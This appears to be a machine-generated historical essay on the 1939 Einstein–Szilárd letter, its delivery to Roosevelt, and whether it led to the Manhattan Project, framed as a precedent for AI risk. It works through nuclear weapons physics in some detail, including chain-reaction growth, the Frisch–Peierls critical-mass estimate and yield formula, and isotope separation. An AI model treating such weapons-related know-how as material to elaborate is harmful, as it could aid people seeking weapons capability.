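# The 1939 Warnings of a German Atomic Bomb as a Precedent for AI

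## What did the physicists warn of in 1939, and what did they ask for?

In the Einstein–Szilárd letter, dated 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein told President Franklin D. Roosevelt that physicists would probably soon release energy from uranium on a large scale, that very powerful bombs might follow, and that Germany appeared to have taken an interest. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian-born physicist living in New York, drafted most of the letter. Roosevelt learned of its contents on 11 October, after Germany had overrun Poland, and appointed a small committee to look into uranium. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Germany had surrendered that May without ever coming close to having an atomic bomb.

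People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the 1939 warnings. Some admire them as a case of experts raising the alarm in time. Others conclude that a country should build a dangerous technology before its enemy does, and still others that such alarms start races. These readings depend on claims about what the physicists knew in 1939, what they wrote and what they wanted Roosevelt to do, so this section first examines the physics and the documents.

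### Fission and the chain reaction

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, fired neutrons at uranium and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy, among the products. Lise Meitner, a colleague of Hahn's who had fled Germany that summer, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that a uranium nucleus had absorbed a neutron and split in two, a process they named fission. One fission releases roughly fifty million times as much energy as burning one carbon atom. That is still a minute amount, so it is useful or dangerous only if an enormous number of nuclei split.

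Szilárd heard in January 1939 that uranium nuclei could be split. In *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), a memoir he dictated onto tape late in life, he recalls seeing at once how this might lead to a chain reaction. A heavy nucleus has more neutrons for each proton than a medium-sized one, so the two fragments of a split uranium nucleus should throw off some of their extra neutrons, which could then split further nuclei. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend, rented a gram of radium, and tested the idea with the physicist Walter Zinn at Columbia University on the afternoon of 3 March 1939. They put the radium inside a block of beryllium to produce slow neutrons, exposed uranium to them, and looked for fast neutrons, which could only have come from fission. They saw about two new neutrons for every neutron that the uranium absorbed. Groups under Enrico Fermi in New York and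 Frédéric Joliot in Paris independently reached the same conclusion at about the same time. The *Memorandum* (1939) of 23 April in Szilárd's papers describes the figure of about two per fission as "almost certain".

Two is enough for a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from one fission cause further fissions. If both neutrons from each fission split another nucleus, one fission leads to 2, then 4, then 8, and after *n* steps to 2ⁿ. A kilogram of uranium contains about 2.5 × 10²⁴ atoms, which is close to 2⁸¹, so some 80 doublings would split all of it. When the neutrons are fast, each step takes around a hundred-millionth of a second, and the whole kilogram would split in less than a millionth of a second, releasing as much energy as roughly 18,000 tons of TNT. Halfway through, after 40 doublings, only about a trillionth of the material has split, and half of the total energy comes in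 the last step.

Real uranium falls far short of this, because many neutrons never cause a fission. The outcome depends on the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another. The reaction dies out if that average is below one, runs steadily if it is exactly one, as in a power reactor, and grows if it is above one.

A chain reaction loses neutrons in two ways. Some escape through the surface of the material. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of them, and above a certain size, called the critical mass, the reaction can sustain itself. Nuclei absorb other neutrons without splitting. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which captures neutrons of middling speed and seldom fissions. Most of the rest is uranium-235, a slightly lighter form (an isotope) that fissions readily, especially when the neutron is slow. The popular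 history *Worlds Within Worlds* recounts Fermi's 1934 discovery that nuclei absorb slow neutrons easily.

A chain reaction in natural uranium therefore requires slowing the neutrons before the uranium-238 can absorb them. A moderator is a material whose light atoms slow neutrons through collisions, much as a billiard ball slows when it hits another. Water was the first candidate. In the spring of 1939 Szilárd, Fermi and their colleague Herbert Anderson ran an experiment with uranium and water and believed they had shown that it would work, until George Placzek, a visiting physicist, pointed out their mistake. Water absorbs neutrons as well as slowing them, and with less water the uranium would capture more. Placzek suggested helium. Szilárd turned instead to graphite, a form of carbon, and in early July his first rough calculations were promising.

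A slow chain reaction in graphite and uranium can run a reactor but would make a weak bomb, because each step takes about a thousandth of a second and the assembly would overheat and come apart long before most of the uranium had split. A bomb needs fast neutrons, and so nearly pure uranium-235 or some equivalent. In the summer of 1939 nobody had a usable quantity of separated uranium-235, and physicists were still arguing over which isotope was fissioning. The physicists who warned Roosevelt were thinking in tons of uranium, and it was only in the spring of 1940 that two physicists in Britain estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 in kilograms.

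### Who they were

Szilárd had no job. He had come to the United States in January 1938 and resigned from Oxford after the Munich crisis that autumn, convinced that war would come within a year. He saw little point in going back to England unless the British would let him, a foreigner, do war work. Columbia let him use its laboratories as a guest for three months, until 1 June 1939. He had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933 and had patented the idea. In early 1939 he had tried and failed to persuade other physicists to keep the neutron results from the Germans.

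Two other Hungarian-born physicists worked closely with Szilárd: Eugene Wigner, at Princeton, and Edward Teller, in Washington. Merle Tuve, an American colleague, called the three the "Hungarian conspiracy", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). Fermi, an Italian Nobel laureate, had left Italy because its anti-Jewish laws threatened his wife. He led the work at Columbia, and was much better known than Szilárd and much less alarmed. Earlier in the year he had put the chance that fission releases neutrons at ten percent, and called that remote. According to Szilárd, both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

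Einstein, the most famous scientist alive, had settled in Princeton in 1933 after the Nazis took power. Szilárd had known him in Berlin, where they had invented a refrigerator pump together. Alexander Sachs, the only non-scientist in the group, was an economist at the Lehman Corporation, an investment company. He had worked in Roosevelt's New Deal administration and could get a meeting with the president.

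### From Belgian uranium to the White House

The letter was at least the third approach to the American government. In the spring Wigner had insisted that the matter was too serious for a few professors to handle alone, and Fermi went to Washington to explain uranium to a Navy committee. He spoke cautiously. Ross Gunn, a Navy adviser, called Tuve to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist, but nothing else came of the meeting. In July Szilárd asked Gunn for money to speed up the experiments. Gunn replied that the Navy had almost no way of paying for such research, though it would like to hear of any results.

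Columbia was no quicker to act. George Pegram, who headed the physics department, agreed that the graphite work looked urgent but thought nothing useful could happen before the autumn because Fermi was in Michigan for the summer. Fermi showed little enthusiasm for the idea in his correspondence. Szilárd later said these two responses were why he went to the government on his own.

In July 1939, before approaching Roosevelt, Szilárd and Wigner wanted someone to warn the Belgians against selling uranium ore to Germany, because the Belgian Congo had the richest known deposits. Szilárd remembered that Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians. In the middle of the month (accounts differ on the day), he and Wigner drove to Peconic, on Long Island, where Einstein was renting a cabin for the summer, to ask for his help.

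Einstein had not thought of a chain reaction in uranium before. He quickly grasped the implications and was willing to help, but would not write to the queen. Szilárd recalled that Einstein offered to write to a Belgian cabinet minister instead, and Stoff's *The “Einstein Letter”*, a historian's short commentary on the document, repeats this account. The draft in Szilárd's papers is addressed to the Belgian ambassador, and the museum also names the ambassador as the addressee. Einstein dictated the letter in German and Wigner wrote it down. Wigner thought it improper to approach a foreign government without the State Department's knowledge, so they planned to send the department a copy and wait two weeks for any objection.

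Up to this point, the plan was to keep uranium from Germany. Nobody had asked the United States to do more than raise any objections it had.

The plan changed because Szilárd distrusted it. He felt that he and Wigner were too inexperienced to deal with governments, so he asked Gustav Stolper, an Austrian economist and fellow refugee, for advice. Stolper sent him to Sachs, who told him that approaching government departments would be a waste of time and that the matter belonged with the White House. Sachs offered to deliver a letter to Roosevelt in person if Einstein would write it. The physicists also considered the aviator Charles Lindbergh as a go-between. According to the University of Washington Information School, they contacted him, but he never answered.

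Wigner had left for California, so Teller drove Szilárd to Peconic for the second visit, which the museum's chronology dates to 30 July and others to 2 August. Stoff counts several drafts of the letter: one Einstein dictated in July, one Szilárd composed in the bath, another after the second visit, and two more after talks with Sachs. Szilárd mailed Einstein the last two, one long and one short, because no one knew how much a president would read about uranium. Einstein preferred the longer one and signed it.

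Accounts differ on how much of the letter was Einstein's own. Lipscombe (2019), in *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb*, says Szilárd wrote it with help from Teller and Wigner, then drove out with the typed copy for Einstein to sign. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project* quotes the biographer Walter Isaacson, who holds that Einstein took a large part in writing and revising it and in deciding how to get it to the president. DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, from the US National Archives, adds Sachs as a third collaborator. Szilárd himself recalled two visits, a dictated first text and a choice between versions, which fits badly with a visit just to get a signature. But the information in the letter and its sense of urgency came from Szilárd.

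### The delivery

Szilárd passed the signed letter to Sachs on 15 August, with a memorandum of his own. On 1 September Germany invaded Poland. September went by, and Szilárd, Wigner and Teller agreed to give Sachs two more weeks before trying another channel.

Writers have explained the delay in several ways. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter*, a history from the US Department of Energy, says Roosevelt was preoccupied with Europe and took more than two months to see Sachs after receiving the letter. The Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* attributes more of the delay to Sachs, who feared that the president would overlook or misunderstand a letter that simply arrived on his desk, and held on to it until he could get a proper meeting. The University of Washington account mentions that Sachs was known as a talker, so Roosevelt's staff kept him at a distance. These explanations can all be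 true, except for OSTI's claim that Roosevelt already had the letter, which was still with Sachs in August and September.

Sachs finally saw the president on 11 October. He wanted to read the material aloud because he thought public men were "punch-drunk with printer's ink". Exactly what Roosevelt heard is uncertain. In the museum's account, Sachs set the letter aside and gave his own summary, beginning with power stations and medicine before turning to bombs. According to OSTI, he read from a covering letter he had written and went through Einstein's main points. According to the Library of Congress, he read Einstein's letter aloud and added comments. The difference matters a little because Einstein and Szilárd had carefully hedged their claims, and Roosevelt may have heard them through a summary by an enthusiast who was not a physicist.

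According to OSTI's history, Roosevelt was noncommittal that day and worried about where to find the money, but he came round over breakfast the next morning. In Sachs's well-known account, he had lain awake thinking how to persuade Roosevelt, and at breakfast he told him about Robert Fulton, the American inventor who offered Napoleon a fleet of steamships for the invasion of England and was sent away. Roosevelt called for a bottle of brandy from Napoleon's time, poured them each a glass, and remarked that Sachs wanted to see that the Nazis did not blow them up. "Precisely," Sachs answered, and Roosevelt told his aide, General Edwin "Pa" Watson, that this required action.

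All of that comes from Sachs's own account, which makes him the hero. The museum's version includes the exchange about the Nazis but not Napoleon or the brandy, and dates it to 11 October. The breakfast may have gone as Sachs described, but the later history doesn't depend on it, because the dated papers show that Roosevelt acted promptly. *Atomic Letters*, by Oettinger, lists them: Sachs's letter to the president on 11 October, a note from Roosevelt to Watson on the 13th, Watson to Einstein on the 17th, and Roosevelt to Einstein on the 19th.

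In a short reply, *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*, Roosevelt (1939) thanked Einstein and reported that he had convened a board, made up of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and the Navy, to "thoroughly investigate the possibilities of your suggestion regarding the element of uranium". He mentioned neither bombs nor Germany. The board became known as the Uranium Committee. Lyman Briggs of the Bureau of Standards led it, and it first met on 21 October.

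### What the letter contains

Einstein began by saying that work by Fermi and Szilárd, which he had seen in manuscript, led him to expect that uranium might soon become an important new source of energy. He called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". He thought it "almost certain" that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium could be achieved in the immediate future, yielding great power and quantities of new radium-like elements. He considered extremely powerful bombs of a new type conceivable but "much less certain".

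Even the letter's more confident claim, that a chain reaction could be achieved in the immediate future, went further than the evidence. Szilárd had only his July calculations on graphite, with no experiment to support them, and Fermi was unpersuaded. Twelve weeks after the date on the letter, Szilárd (1939) wrote in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, a memorandum for Briggs, that nobody could yet forecast the success or failure of a large test "with any degree of assurance". "Immediate" was also wrong, since the first chain reaction came in December 1942, more than three years after the letter. The delay was partly due to the slow start of the American work. By Szilárd's account, no experiment in the United States aimed at a chain reaction between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

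The letter said that one such bomb, carried by boat and exploded in a port, might destroy the port and some of the country around it, but might well be too heavy for an aircraft. Stoff attributes the expected weight to how little was known: no one had achieved a chain reaction or identified the isotope that could sustain one, so the physicists assumed a very large mass of uranium. Szilárd's memorandum for Briggs gives an idea of the scale. He proposed a cube of about 100 metric tons of graphite, some four metres on a side, with 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide embedded in it, which no aircraft of 1939 could have carried. He understood that such a pile was different from a bomb. In the memorandum sent to Roosevelt with the letter, he treated it as an open question whether a chain reaction could run on fast neutrons, and thought that if it could, extremely dangerous bombs would be easy to make.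 The letter doesn't make this distinction and presents the bombs as a consequence of the chain reaction.

Einstein's letter gives only two pieces of evidence about Germany, both at the very end. Germany had stopped the sale of uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. And the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, whose father Ernst was the second-ranking official in the German foreign ministry, was attached to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin. Einstein wrote that scientists there were repeating some of the American work on uranium, and he suggested that the family connection might explain why Germany had acted so early.

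This intelligence was thin. A government can have several reasons to hold back a mineral, and any competent physics institute in 1939 would have been repeating the American experiments, just as the Americans had repeated Hahn's. Neither fact pointed to a weapons programme, and Einstein did not claim that one existed. He reported what he understood to be the case and how it "might perhaps" be understood. Szilárd was more certain. According to Stoff, he thought the halt in uranium sales could mean only that Germany was working on a bomb.

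Next to the forecast and the German evidence, the requests are modest. Einstein suggested that Roosevelt might appoint someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep in permanent touch with the physicists. This person would have two jobs:

- to keep government departments informed and recommend action to them, with particular attention to securing a supply of uranium ore, since the United States had only poor ore and the best was in the Congo;
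- to speed up the experiments, which were then running on university budgets, by finding money from private donors where it was needed, and perhaps by getting help from industrial laboratories.

The physicists asked for contact with the government, uranium and research funds, but they planned to raise the money from foundations. The Library of Congress calls the request for funding somewhat backhanded, and Szilárd confirms that this was deliberate. He and his friends wanted the government's blessing to help them approach the foundations. He had not yet decided whether the work should belong to government or to industry. On 16 October, in the week between Roosevelt's breakfast with Sachs and Roosevelt's reply to Einstein, Szilárd asked the research director of the Union Carbide and Carbon company to lend or give him about $2,000 worth of graphite, which he promised to return undamaged. The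 director said he would not gamble with his stockholders' money and offered to sell him the graphite. When the Uranium Committee met that Saturday, money came up more or less by accident, and Szilárd left with a promise of $6,000.

The letter does not ask the United States to build an atomic bomb, though later summaries often say it does. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which prints the full text, introduces it as an appeal to begin American nuclear weapons research immediately, and Lipscombe writes that Einstein urged the country to start work on its own atomic weapons. Stoff strays furthest from the text, calling it a master plan for the Manhattan Project, the Army programme that built the bombs. OSTI comes closer, describing it as a plea for the government to support research, as Germany seemed to be doing.

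The looser reading has some merit, though. A president who hears that a hostile power may be seeking a bomb that could wreck a port, and that his own physicists need money for the same line of research, can conclude that his country should seek one too. Whatever Szilárd intended, he had put the German threat and the American research in the same two-page letter. If Sachs quoted him correctly, Roosevelt saw the point as defence, and it was hard to imagine a defence against such a bomb other than having one.

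Only Einstein signed the letter. The FDR Library's *Einstein Letter* (2011) attributes this to his international reputation and the fact that he already knew the Roosevelts personally. Szilárd had neither advantage. After his meeting at the graphite company, he felt he had convinced nobody because he was a foreigner whose name meant nothing to them. Isaacson observes that Einstein knew little of the nuclear physics behind the bomb, and he had first heard of the chain reaction only weeks before. The letter therefore carried Einstein's authority, but he relied on Szilárd for the science. Fermi, who knew the science as well as anybody and doubted that the matter was urgent, was named in the letter only as support.

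Between mid-July and early August 1939, the physicists' effort to keep uranium out of German hands became a proposal to speed up uranium research in America. They feared that Hitler might get an atomic bomb. Six years later, only the United States, the country they had warned, had one, which raises the question of whether their warning brought about the danger.

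## Did the letter cause the Manhattan Project?

Popular accounts often present the bomb as a direct result of the letter. *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026), for example, says that Roosevelt set up the Manhattan Project on Einstein and Szilárd's recommendation, though it later gives much of the credit to two refugees in England and to a decision of October 1941. In 1939 Roosevelt set up only a committee of three officials. The Army became involved in the summer of 1942, nearly three years after the letter. For most of that time, American work on uranium was a small research programme aimed mainly at power, and a British report did more than the letter to turn it into a weapons programme.

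### The Uranium Committee

Smyth describes the Uranium Committee's work in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history that the government released six days after Hiroshima. Sachs, Szilárd, Wigner and Teller joined the three members for the first meeting in October 1939, and a memorandum by Szilárd largely set the agenda. On 1 November the committee reported to Roosevelt that uranium might yield both power and a bomb, and recommended buying 50 tons of uranium oxide and 4 tons of graphite. Szilárd had wanted about 100 tons of graphite for a large test. Four tons was enough only to measure how many neutrons carbon absorbs.

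The $6,000 promised to Szilárd came from the Army and Navy, and Briggs did not report the transfer until 20 February 1940. By November 1940 the Columbia group had spent only about $3,200 of it, on graphite and cadmium.

Einstein wrote twice more that spring. In March he suggested holding back publications that might help the Germans, and in April he asked for faster research, according to *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, Ruzza's essay on whether the letter's history could have gone differently. The committee met again on 28 April, six months after its first meeting. By then its members knew that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, and they had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was now working on uranium. They still made no definite recommendation, preferring to wait for Columbia's measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbed. The result came in May and showed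 that carbon absorbed fewer than physicists had thought, so graphite would probably work as a moderator. On 15 June a group of advisers asked for $40,000 for further measurements and $100,000 for a larger experiment.

Before anyone could act on that request, Vannevar Bush took control of the Uranium Committee. Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution in Washington, wanted the government to organise scientists for a war he thought the United States would have to join. Gosling (1999), in *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history, reports that with France about to fall, Bush needed less than ten minutes to win Roosevelt's approval for a National Defense Research Committee. Bush put the Uranium Committee under it, dropped the military members and barred scientists born abroad from membership. That excluded the men who had started the effort, though one member continued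 to consult Wigner and Teller. Columbia got its $40,000 contract in November 1940.

Szilárd and Wigner complained that the committee had delayed the project, and Smyth's dates support the complaint. The committee took four months to provide $6,000 and six months to hold a second meeting, and another five months passed between the June request and the Columbia contract. Not all of this was Briggs's fault, since Bush's reorganisation caused some of the last delay. The physicists also had no faster way to get funding, and they were still better off with a slow committee than with no money.

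Money was only part of the trouble. Briggs was mainly interested in producing power, according to NIST's *World War II Research (1941-45)*, an official history of his bureau. In June 1941 a New Hampshire man wrote to the White House, alarmed by a scientist's prediction that households would one day keep a thousand years' worth of fuel in the cellar. Briggs replied that there was no need "to feel unduly alarmed about smashing atoms". The next month his committee proposed spending $167,000 on a pilot plant for heavy water, an alternative to graphite as a reactor moderator, and $8,000 on studying plutonium, a new element that, like uranium, turned out to be usable in bombs.

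Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, writes in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) that in early 1941 the committee considered bombs possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon. Outside reviewers were not much more encouraging. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, had been lobbying for a faster pace, and in April Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent opinion. Arthur Compton, a Chicago physicist, led the review. His group reported in May that uranium research might produce radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943 and later a power source for ships, but no bomb before 1945. According to Gosling, the group discussed only bombs that used slow neutrons, which could not have made a good bomb. A second report in July promised no immediate applications.

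### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

By then two physicists at the University of Birmingham, Meitner's nephew Frisch and the German refugee Rudolf Peierls, had worked out how to make a bomb small enough for an aircraft. Both counted as enemy aliens. The British let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive than radar, according to Mark Chadwick's *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021).

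*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) examined what would happen in nearly pure uranium-235, a case that nobody seemed to have considered seriously. It ruled out the kind of bomb that physicists had imagined until then, with tons of uranium and a moderator. The neutrons in such a bomb would take at least a ten-thousandth of a second to multiply by *e* (about 2.7), so the uranium would blow itself apart with only about the force of ordinary explosives.

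With the uranium-238 removed, Frisch and Peierls expected almost every collision to cause a fission, whatever the neutron's speed. The bomb would then need no moderator, and its size would depend mainly on how far a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. They took the metal's density as 15 grams, or about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei, per cubic centimetre. They assumed a fission cross-section, the target area of each nucleus, of 10⁻²³ square centimetres. The average distance is one divided by the product of the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and the cross-section, or 2.6 centimetres. With 2.3 new neutrons from each fission, the critical radius is 0.8 of that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A uranium sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

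Speed mattered as much as size. A fast neutron covers 2.6 centimetres in 2.6 billionths of a second, so the number of neutrons would grow by a factor of *e* every four billionths of a second, about 25,000 times faster than in the slow reaction. To estimate how much energy comes out before the sphere flies apart, they used

E ≈ 0.2 M (r/τ)² (√(r/r₀) − 1)

where M is the mass, r the radius, r₀ the critical radius and τ the growth time. The term M(r/τ)² is roughly the energy needed to throw the metal outwards so fast that the sphere thins out within one growth time, which ends the reaction. The last factor is zero at the critical radius and rises as the sphere gets bigger. For 4.7 kilograms, with twice the critical radius, the formula gives 4 × 10²⁰ ergs, a tenth of all the fission energy in the metal. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) converts this to about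 10,000 tons of TNT, and points out that many printed copies of the memorandum garble the formula by stretching the square root over the −1.

Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass, about a pound, was far too low. Mark Chadwick gives the correct figure for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 as 46 kilograms, more than seventy times theirs. They assumed a fast-neutron cross-section about eight times the modern value. At a given density, the critical mass varies inversely with the cube of the cross-section, so that mistake alone would have made their estimate several hundred times too low. They also ignored scattering off nuclei, which keeps neutrons inside the sphere longer, and this omission partly offset the error. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) calls both assumptions physically wrong and notes that their cross-section was twenty times the one known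 in 1940. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless judges the analysis fundamentally sound. A bomber can carry 46 kilograms, so their main conclusion survived. The error may even have strengthened their case, because such a small critical mass made a bomb seem only months away.

Getting the uranium-235 was the hard part. Frisch and Peierls proposed heating one wall of a narrow tube and cooling the other, so that the lighter isotope collects near the hot side and rises. They estimated that about 100,000 such tubes would yield 100 grams a day.

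Einstein's letter had asked Roosevelt for a contact man, ore and research money. In the less technical half of their memorandum, Frisch and Peierls asked for a bomb. They had no information that anyone else had thought of one, but all the data were in print, so they considered it quite conceivable that Germany was building one. They warned that no shelter would protect a population and that "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Production should therefore start as soon as possible, they wrote, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb. They added that the radioactivity would kill so many civilians that the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use. Nothing in their memorandum depends on Einstein's letter.

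### The MAUD report

The British government took the memorandum seriously and set up the MAUD Committee under the physicist George Thomson in the spring of 1940. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, soon saw that the memorandum's critical mass must be wrong. The American physicist Merle Tuve had published measurements in 1939, months before Frisch and Peierls did their calculation, that implied a cross-section about 25 times smaller than the one they guessed. Chadwick suspected that Tuve's figure was too low, and had his laboratory in Liverpool measure the cross-section again with Frisch's help. In May 1941 Compton's reviewers in the United States were still thinking about slow neutrons.

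The committee finished its work in July 1941. In the Nuclear Museum's *MAUD Committee Report* (1941), which reproduces part of the text, the members say they had started "with more skepticism than belief". They now considered a uranium bomb practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. Their estimates were specific:

- A bomb with about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT.
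- Two pieces of the metal, fired together in a double gun weighing no more than a ton, would set it off, and a modern bomber could carry the whole device.
- A plant costing about £5 million could make a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month.
- The material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

To show what a bomb equivalent to 1,800 tons of TNT would do, the MAUD Report described the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship in Halifax, Nova Scotia, which destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile. The report also argued that the effort would not be wasted if the war ended before a bomb was ready, because no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon.

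Britain's MAUD Committee was too optimistic. The first bombs came about a year and a half later than it had predicted, and the Americans spent roughly a hundred times its estimate for a plant, counting all the methods they tried. But it had estimated the weight of uranium a bomb needed, the cost of a plant and a completion date that fell within the war, which the American Uranium Committee had never done. It had also heard that the Americans were working mainly on nuclear energy, and it recommended sending some of its members to the United States.

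### Oliphant, Bush and the decision of October 1941

Mark Oliphant, the physicist in charge of Frisch and Peierls at Birmingham, flew to the United States in August 1941, partly to find out why nobody there had responded to the British papers. He found that Briggs had locked them in a safe without showing them to the rest of his committee. Oliphant then visited the country's leading physicists and told them bluntly that a bomb was possible and that Britain could not afford to build it alone.

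How much Oliphant changed is debatable. Wellerstein says his visit got the British conclusion through and caught Bush's attention. Smyth mentions it as one of several informal discussions. According to Gosling, a draft of the MAUD report reached Bush and his deputy, Harvard president James Conant, in July, a month before Oliphant arrived. If so, Bush already knew the British view, and Oliphant's contribution was probably to rouse the scientists who then pressed Bush to act on it.

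The Americans had reasons of their own by then. Smyth records new measurements of uranium-235 and growing confidence that it could be separated, and he insists that Compton's reviewers reached their conclusions without seeing the British report. Conant later named two influences on the government, the physicists in England and Lawrence's proposal to use plutonium. But *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, calls the MAUD report the most important single stimulus that summer after the Academy's own reviews. The timing supports the case for British influence, because the Academy had reported twice before the British draft arrived and had disappointed Bush both times.

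On 9 October 1941, almost exactly two years after Sachs's visit, Bush went to the White House without waiting for a third Academy report. He told Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace what the British had found, what a bomb might cost and how uncertain it all was. Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether the United States could build one and at what price, and to explore construction with the Army, but not to go into production without consulting him again. Roosevelt promised money from a special source and restricted policy to a small group of senior officials that did not include Briggs.

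The rest of the evidence arrived within weeks. James Chadwick told two American visitors to England that, given pure uranium-235, there was a 99 percent chance of an explosive reaction. In November, Compton's third report put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of separation at $50–100 million. Conant announced an "all out" effort on 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The decision to enlarge the work therefore came before the United States entered the war, though the war removed any limit on spending. Roosevelt returned Compton's report to Bush in January 1942 with a note reading "OK" and advice to keep it in his own safe.

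In May 1942 Bush's advisers could not tell which way of making bomb material would work best, so they recommended pursuing all of them. This required factories, and Bush passed their construction to the Army Corps of Engineers, which set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August. Leslie Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took charge in September. On 2 December Fermi's graphite reactor in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, and on 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants.

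Smyth's and Gosling's figures give an idea of how late the real commitment came:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 from the Army and Navy for materials |
| November 1940 | $40,000 contract with Columbia |
| November 1941 | about $300,000 approved in total, for sixteen projects |
| December 1942 | $500 million itemised in the plan Roosevelt approved |
| End of the war | about $2.2 billion spent |

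Two years after the letter reached Roosevelt, the government had approved about one seven-thousandth of the final cost. By then the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 prices. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which compares the project's plant and labour force to those of the American car industry. Turnover was high, and perhaps half a million people worked on it during the war.

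### Would it have happened without the letter?

Wellerstein thinks that very little would have changed without the letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, so something like the Uranium Committee might have formed anyway. Ruzza lends this some support, reporting that Sachs learned of the Navy's lukewarm opinion of uranium from the president himself. Wellerstein adds that the United States may not have needed the committee. By early 1941 it had failed to persuade the people who mattered, and he doubts that the country would have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 if the effort had stayed at that point. The British pushed it forward, and Bush, who owed his own position to the fall of France, took over the work from the committee.

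Ruzza also concludes that the outcome would have been much the same, but for a different reason. He treats the letter as the start of the chain of events that ended in Hiroshima, and asks whether anything in 1939 could have interrupted it. He argues that Szilárd was too determined to give up. If Einstein had declined, Szilárd would have found another sympathiser among the refugees, perhaps Fermi. He had already tried Lindbergh as a second courier and set Sachs a deadline. Roosevelt acted as a precaution, while his country was still at peace, and would probably have done the same a few weeks earlier or later.

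Ruzza overstates his case. Fermi's caution was one reason the Navy had done so little. Lindbergh publicly opposed American entry into the war in September 1939, which left Sachs as the only route to Roosevelt. Szilárd's other approaches that year, to Gunn, Columbia and Union Carbide, got him almost nothing. He would certainly have kept trying, but as a foreigner without a job he might not have reached the president. Wellerstein's argument is safer because it holds even if Szilárd had failed. It depends only on the MAUD report and someone in Washington with the power to act on it, and neither came from the letter.

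Other historians give the letter more weight. Gosling treats Roosevelt's approval of uranium research in October 1939 as the first of many decisions that led to the Manhattan Project, and says the $500 million followed logically from it. He also writes that no single decision created the project. That seems right, but the later decisions might have been made without the first. *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007) quotes the historian Stanley Goldberg, who holds that Bush made the decision in April 1941, the month he commissioned the Academy review. Two discouraging reports followed, so Goldberg's date makes sense only if Bush had already made up his mind and wanted the reviewers to supply the case for it. Bush did keep sending the reviewers back until they supplied that case.

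The strongest case for the letter's influence is its effect on reactor research. Until June 1940 the Uranium Committee was the only American official body dealing with uranium, and its grant paid for the graphite that Fermi, Szilárd and Anderson used to measure how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Their result made a graphite reactor look feasible, and the Columbia work led to the Chicago reactor of 1942. Reactors turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which the United States used in the Nagasaki bomb. The MAUD Committee's report had dismissed plutonium, so the letter mainly influenced the Nagasaki bomb, while the British mainly influenced the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

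Even so, the head start was small. Before Bush's organisation signed its first contract, the letter had led to the purchase of about $3,200 worth of materials. Without the letter, Bush's organisation could have paid for the same measurements in late 1940, which would have set the reactor work back by some months. That delay would hardly have affected whether the United States ever built a bomb, but it might have affected whether it had one before Japan surrendered.

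### Why the government publicised Einstein's part

Wellerstein suggests why the letter became famous even if it did little. When the government distributed Smyth's history in 1945, it put loose copies of Einstein's letter in many of the books. He reads this as self-justification. The United States had just destroyed two cities with a new weapon, and few people would feel able to object if Einstein, the most admired scientist in the world and a well-known pacifist, had thought the bomb necessary. Wellerstein adds that the story also suited Einstein, because it made him seem more important and so gave him more influence. In 1946, *Time* put him on its cover in front of a mushroom cloud bearing E = mc², an equation that explains why fission releases energy but not how to build a bomb.

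This motive is an inference, since Wellerstein cites no document in which an official states it, but the history in those copies makes it more plausible. Smyth mentions Einstein's letter in a single clause, as support for what Sachs told Roosevelt, and attributes the decision to expand the work to the Academy's report and the information from Britain. The government had also kept Einstein out of the work on the bomb. In late 1941 Bush considered asking him to help with separating isotopes by diffusion but decided not to press for it, partly because officials did not think he was politically reliable.

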